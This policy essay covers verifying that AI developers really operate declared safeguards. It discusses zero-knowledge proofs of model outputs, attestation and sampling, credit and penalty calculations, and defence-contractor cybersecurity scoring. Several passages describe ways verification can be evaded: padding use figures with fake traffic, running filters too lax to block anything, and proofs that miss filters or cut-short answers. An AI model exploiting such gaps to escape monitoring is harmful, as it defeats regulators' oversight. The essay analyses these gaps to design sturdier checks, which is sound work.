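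To make the proof, the company turns the model's calculations into a huge set of equations. Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, where each result is a sum of many products. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how a method called sumcheck lets the checker verify such a sum without adding up all the terms. In each round, the checker sends a random number and the company replies with a short formula. Each round halves the problem, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. A company that began with a false total would almost certainly give an inconsistent reply, because it couldn't predict the random numbers. For steps that aren't simple sums, the proof uses tables of permitted inputs and outputs.

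Checking a proof is quick compared with making one. To make one, the company has to account for every intermediate value in the model, using exact arithmetic that AI chips aren't designed for. Proving has become much faster, though. Gao and colleagues cite a system from 2022 that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. The newest measurements for large language models come from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents one proof system and describes another, Anthropic's FlashProve. The table compares both systems with zkLLM, a system from 2024. The systems ran on different chips and proved different things, so the times are only a rough guide.

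| System | Model | Proving time on one chip | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

Proving an answer with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing it, and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Proving a million such requests would cost $64,000, but proving a random sample of 300 would cost about $19. An auditor would receive around 42 gigabytes of proofs for the sample and could check them in an hour and a half on a single processor core. The company would have to commit to all its answers before the auditor chose the sample.

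Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including the random choice of words and the point at which the model stopped. They aren't zero-knowledge, because they leak information about the model. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so Sable suits open-weight models. FlashProve hides the weights but proves less. By default it checks only one token in each window of 1,024, and an answer that the company cut short still passes as a complete, shorter one.

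Both systems also require the company to run a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B gave the same most likely next token as the original 86.3 per cent of the time. A safety evaluation of the original might therefore not apply to the version that the proof covers, so evaluators would have to test that version too. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to prove answers from models as companies normally run them. Its main reported proof took 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, about a fiftieth the size of Qwen2.5-32B.

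A proof about the model's weights wouldn't show whether a separate filter ran. The company could include the filter in the calculation it proves, but the proof would also have to show that the service withheld any answer the filter blocked. Attestation currently takes much less computation for this purpose, but the regulator has to trust the hardware. Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful when the regulator doesn't trust it, or when a mistake would be serious enough to justify the extra computation.

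### Matching the checks to the four links

Every method needs a precise declaration to check against, such as the hash of a filter and a list of the services it runs on. No method by itself shows how much harm a safeguard prevents, although sampling can measure how many dangerous requests the service blocks. If a developer measured the effect by helping randomly chosen business customers switch on a filter, logs or attestation could confirm which customers ran it.

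| Method | Declared: what the company must specify | Present | In use | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced sampling | What the safeguard blocks, and on which services | Yes, if it visibly blocks a test request | Estimate for each service sampled | Block rate on test requests, but not harm prevented |
| Comparison with a reference copy | The exact model and its settings | Evidence about the model, but seldom about filters | Evidence for each host, though small substitutions can escape | No |
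| Signed logs | What the log records, and for which requests | Only if the entries are true | Share of requests, if the entries are true and complete | No |
| Hardware attestation | The hash of the code or model | Yes, if the hardware is secure | Yes, for each response with a valid signature | No, since a weak filter gets the same signature |
| Rerunning past requests | The model, filter and settings | Yes, if the rerun matches | Estimate from the random share rerun | No, unless someone also assesses the answers |
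| Zero-knowledge proof | A commitment to the weights, and to the filter if included | Yes, for whatever the proof covers | Yes, for each answer proved | No |

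## Setting the credit so that use pays better than declaration

Even a cheap and accurate check won't get a company to run a safeguard if leaving it off pays better. Running a filter takes computing power, slows down answers and sometimes blocks harmless requests, so the rewards and penalties have to outweigh those drawbacks.

### The company's calculation

Suppose a regulator grants a credit worth C to any company that declares a feature. Installing the feature costs k and operating it costs o. If the company leaves it idle, inspectors find out with probability q, and the company then loses L, which covers fines, any credit it must give back and lost business. Ignoring any private benefit from the feature, the company compares:

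idle feature = C − k − qL

operating feature = C − k − o

The company therefore operates the feature only if o ≤ qL. The credit and the installation cost don't affect this decision because they are the same whether or not the company operates the feature. A larger credit leads more companies to install the feature, but doesn't give any of them a reason to operate it.

If C = 10, k = 2 and o = 5, in millions of dollars a year, an idle feature earns the company 8 when nobody checks, and an operating one earns 3. If L = 30, inspectors must check and catch an idle feature with a probability of at least 5/30, or about 17 per cent, for operating it to pay as well as leaving it idle. Inspectors who visit one company in five and catch 90 per cent of the idle features they examine will catch 18 per cent of all idle features, which is just enough.

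The regulator's job is easier when the feature also benefits the company. If the feature saves the company 2 a year by preventing embarrassing incidents, its net operating cost falls to 3, and checks need to succeed only one time in ten.

A capped fine can make the condition impossible to meet. Monitoring like OpenAI's, which added about 20 per cent to computing costs, would cost $20 million a year for a developer that spends $100 million on the monitored computing. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so for a single violation the developer would save money by leaving the monitoring off even if it were certain to be caught. If the chance of discovery were one in four, a fine would have to cover 80 violations before the expected penalty matched the cost of monitoring.

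A developer can commit several violations by breaking its framework on several models or repeating a false statement, but courts have yet to decide how to count them. Other laws scale penalties better with the length of the violation or the size of the company. Texas's maximum daily penalty of $40,000 adds up to $14.6 million over a year. The EU's maximum of 3 per cent of turnover is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, so a one-in-fifteen chance of the full fine would justify a safeguard costing €20 million.

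*Navigating AI Compliance, Part 2* (Tkeshelashvili and Saade, 2025) lists reputational harm and loss of public trust alongside fines as consequences of non-compliance. If exposure would cost the developer $100 million in lost business, a one-in-five chance of discovery would be enough to make use pay better than declaration, even under SB 53. But this works only if customers learn that the safeguard was idle and object, and business customers who wanted faster answers may have preferred it off.

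### Credit designs compared

The table applies several designs to the same example. A company that neither declares nor installs anything earns zero, except under the low default, where it earns 2.

| Design | Idle feature earns | Operating feature earns | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit on declaration | 8 | 3 | Nobody checks |
| Credit in proportion to measured use | −2 | 3 | The measurement is accurate |
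| Provisional credit: 4 at first, 6 after a later check | 2.6 | 3 | The check catches 90% of idle features |
| Withdrawal with repayment | 5.5 | 3 | Checks find one idle feature in four |
| Withdrawal with repayment and a fine of 20 | 0.5 | 3 | Checks find one idle feature in four |
| Default credit of 2, or 10 with evidence of use | 0 | 2.5 | Evidence costs 0.5 and is hard to fake |
| Legal defence that the company must prove | −2 | 3 | The defence is worth 10 because there is a one-in-ten chance of a claim for 100 |

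The simplest fix is to give credit in proportion to use. Each extra tenth of use then earns the company 1 in credit and costs it 0.5, so it gains by extending the filter to every service. American regulators took this approach with flexible-fuel cars, though they set the share of use too high. For deliberate misuse, the credit should depend on the least protected service instead of the average, because attackers can choose which service to use. A legal presumption is hard to divide into tenths, but a court can limit it to the services where the safeguard ran.

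A provisional credit suits a feature too new to have a record of use. In the example, though, using the feature earns only slightly more than leaving it off. If the later check caught only 80 per cent of idle features, leaving the feature off would earn 3.2 and become the better choice. The regulator could hold back more of the credit until the check, but then the company has to pay for the feature long before it receives most of the reward.

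Repayment alone is a weak deterrent, because a company that gets caught is only 2 units worse off than if it had never taken part. For repayment alone to deter companies, checks would have to catch idle features half the time. A company also can't hand back a legal presumption it has already used to discourage a lawsuit. Withdrawal should therefore apply to the whole period in which the feature was idle, and reopen any cases the company settled by relying on the presumption.

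With a low default, the regulator doesn't have to search for idle features, because a company that supplies no evidence gets little credit. But the evidence has to be cheap. Moving from the default to the full credit brings in 8, and installing and operating the feature costs 7, so a company won't install and operate it if the evidence costs more than 1.

Putting the burden of proof on the company works similarly, but only once someone sues. It is most useful for harms that victims notice and can trace. It adds little in a disaster that would bankrupt the company anyway, so safeguards against catastrophes also need routine checks.

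### A Texas-style defence that depends on use

Texas's defence, as enacted, doesn't require a company to show that any safeguard was running. A version tied to use could read:

> A defendant is not liable for a violation if it proves that (1) before the violation, it had told the attorney general what its safeguard was meant to prevent and which services it covered; (2) records made at the time show that the safeguard was operating on the service involved when the harm occurred; (3) in the previous 12 months, an assessor whom the defendant did not choose had found that the safeguard blocked at least the declared share of test requests; and (4) it corrected the violation within 30 days of discovering it. If the defendant cannot produce the records, the court must treat the safeguard as not operating.

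In the weapons-filter case, the developer could use this defence for harm done through its own app, but not for harm done through the API, where the filter was off. The third condition rules out a filter that runs everywhere but stops almost nothing.

The draft works better for single incidents than for discrimination, which may only show up across thousands of decisions. For discrimination, the company should have to prove what share of those decisions the safeguard covered. The rule on missing records is harsh on a company that loses its logs by accident. But the company controls the logs, and losing the defence doesn't make it liable, because the state still has to prove the violation.

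O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) suggest in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that companies could receive a rebuttable presumption of compliance only for the time they were properly using approved AI tools that automate compliance work. A company that gave a tool misleading or incomplete information would get no protection. They add that regulators would need to be confident that the tools produce the intended safety results in deployment, because otherwise the presumption would reward companies just for installing them.

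### Defence contractors' cybersecurity scores

American defence contractors were moving from declared to verified safeguards until the government stopped the process in July 2026. Contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified military information must meet 110 security requirements, and for years the Pentagon mostly relied on their own statements that they did. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently meet the requirements, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

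Contractors score themselves. They start from a perfect score of 110 and lose points for each unmet requirement, down to a minimum of −203. The government's inspectors, DIBCAC (2020), explained that partial implementation earns almost no credit.

In October 2021 LOGZONE, a Navy contractor in Alabama, gave itself a cybersecurity score of 110. DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026) reports that inspectors scored it at −170 in 2024. The company agreed to pay $507,144 to settle the government's claim that it had knowingly failed to comply. This is one extreme case, so it can't establish how large the gap between self-assessed and inspected scores is across the sector.

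Surveys suggest that other contractors doubt their own scores. The average self-score was −25 in 2022 and −12 in 2024, according to MeriTalk. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the average had reached +51 by 2026, but that the share of contractors who were very or extremely confident in their score had fallen from 94 per cent in 2024 to 65 per cent. Some contractors surely improved their security as compulsory certification approached, but the loss of confidence suggests that part of the rise did not reflect better security. CyberSheath, which published the survey, sells compliance services, and a third of respondents had not submitted a score.

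By contrast, Kiteworks' survey, *273 DIB Contractors Reveal CMMC 2.0 Readiness Gaps*, found that 96 per cent of contractors were confident that their score would survive scrutiny, but only 29 per cent had both a current score and a government-authorised platform to support it.

The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it established in 2020 and later simplified. In November 2025, it began requiring self-assessment for some contracts. It planned to require many companies with sensitive defence information to get an outside assessment every three years, starting in November 2026, and eventually to have government inspectors assess those with the most critical information.

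GAO gives official estimates of $4,042 to $117,768 per assessment, depending on the type. The Small Business Administration estimated that outside certification would cost up to about $593,800 per small firm, according to the law firm Troutman (2026). The higher figure probably includes the cost of preparation. Small businesses make up about three quarters of the sector.

There were also few assessors. Infonaligy's *CMMC Level 2 Assessment Bottleneck* says that only 1,042 of the 76,598 companies that needed certification had it by early 2026. Host's *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (2026) cites experts who wanted thousands of assessors instead of about 100. But ISI's *CMMC Bottleneck* reports that assessors completed only 125 of a possible 1,496 certifications in February, and attributes the gap mainly to contractors who weren't ready. ISI sells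 advice to such contractors, but its figures also show a shortage ahead. Even at full capacity, assessors would have needed more than four years to certify the remaining companies, and certificates expire after three.

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the outside assessments, citing their cost to small businesses. Self-assessments remain compulsory, and government inspectors check selected companies, according to the Department of War's *About CMMC*. A contractor can get conditional status, a kind of provisional credit, with some requirements unmet. It has 180 days to fix them, but it confirms the fixes itself, without an outside check at the end.

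By September the Pentagon had received more than 1,100 responses to its review, and over half supported the pause. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wanted to replace occasional assessments with continuous ones but acknowledged that the department still had to work out how to prove compliance. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the reform task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. The Cyber AB, the assessors' accreditation body, has an obvious stake in the reform. Its *Response to the DoW’s Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden RFI* argues for cutting duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations.

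The incentive calculation suggests an option between certifying every company and trusting every company. If the penalty were six times the cost of complying, reliably inspecting a random sixth of companies would be enough. Over three years, that means about 355 inspections a month, well within the assessors' existing capacity.

The LOGZONE settlement falls far short of such a penalty. Poireault reports that contractors now budget an average of $155,204 a year for compliance. Over the nearly four years covered by the allegations, that would total about $595,000, which is more than the company paid. LOGZONE's own costs may have been much lower, since 256 Today's *DOJ’s Huntsville cybersecurity settlement sends message to defense contractors* puts the two contracts at only about $680,000 in total. But for a company with average costs, the settlement alone would be too small to make compliance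 the less expensive choice, however often inspectors came. A penalty of six times the average budget for three years would be about $2.8 million, which many small firms couldn't pay. For them, a regulator has to inspect more often or make compliance cheaper.

### Objections to verified credits

The burden on small firms is a serious objection in defence. It is a weaker one for frontier AI, where the strictest American duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but it matters more for the small businesses that build products on those developers' models. A developer could spare these customers an audit of their own by giving them signed records of when its filter ran.

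Verification could also make companies less honest about their failings. Many contractors evidently admitted poor security before certification became a condition of contracts, since their average self-scores were negative for years. Once a score decides who can win work, the same admission can lose a company that work. Regulators can reduce this problem by setting much smaller penalties for faults that companies report themselves. In the example with L = 30 and a one-in-six chance of discovery, a company that hides an idle feature loses 5 on average, so it has a reason to report the feature if doing so loses it only 2.

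Companies may also declare less. That does little harm under a voluntary credit, where a company that doesn't use its filter stops claiming the reward. It is more worrying under laws like SB 53, where higher fines would encourage vaguer frameworks. A legislature that raises the maximum fine should therefore also specify what developers must declare, including which services each safeguard covers.

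Companies can report use without disclosing the trade secrets in a filter's rules or a model's weights, because a regulator needs only counts of requests and filter runs to calculate the credit. The regulator should still keep the detailed counts confidential, because a public list of unprotected services would help attackers. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that regulators' own AI systems could answer companies' compliance questions without any human official reading the confidential details, unless a dispute made them relevant.

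Companies will also try to game any measure of use. Suppose a filter runs on 10,000 of 100,000 customer requests. The company could send itself 900,000 harmless automated requests with the filter on, and the measured share would rise from 10 to 91 per cent. A regulator can exclude the company's own traffic, but the company could still run the filter on settings so lax that it blocks nothing. The regulator could detect this by counting how many dangerous test requests the filter blocks, but a filter that blocks everything would get a perfect score. The regulator then has to count wrongly blocked requests too, and each extra measure adds to the cost.

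A company can still cheat a credit for use, but doing so is harder. Under a credit for declaration, a company with an idle filter can collect the full reward without lying. To collect a credit for use without running the filter on real traffic, it has to falsify records or generate fake traffic, which exposes it to fraud claims and requires the staff who do the work to keep quiet.

### Waiting until compliance is cheap

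O'Keefe and Frazier propose easing the compliance burden with an "automatability trigger", a legal mechanism that phases duties in as AI becomes able to do the compliance work. Their example is a law against exporting the weights of models that would help a novice to engineer a pathogen. It would take effect one month after the US commerce secretary found that an automated tool could identify the models covered. The tool would have to wrongly flag no more than 1 per cent of harmless models, miss no more than 1 per cent of dangerous ones, and cost at most $10,000 per model. All these numbers are placeholders for legislators to change.

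A trigger of this kind limits the cost for every company, whereas a compute threshold exempts only the smaller ones. It also gives software developers reason to expect a market for compliance tools. Human review would still be necessary, because if 10 models in 1,000 were dangerous, a tool that met both error limits could flag about 10 harmless models along with the 10 dangerous ones. Some burdens, such as a compulsory waiting period before release, would remain however good the tools became.

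The main risk, which O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge, is that dangerous abilities arrive before the tools do. A commerce secretary who opposed the law could also delay it indefinitely by never making the finding. Setting a fixed date by which the duties apply even without the finding would limit both problems, but it would raise costs if the tools are late.

For some duties, a legislature could require records of use now, because software can already log whether a filter ran and send test requests at little cost. It could save the trigger for duties that still depend on scarce experts, such as judging whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon.
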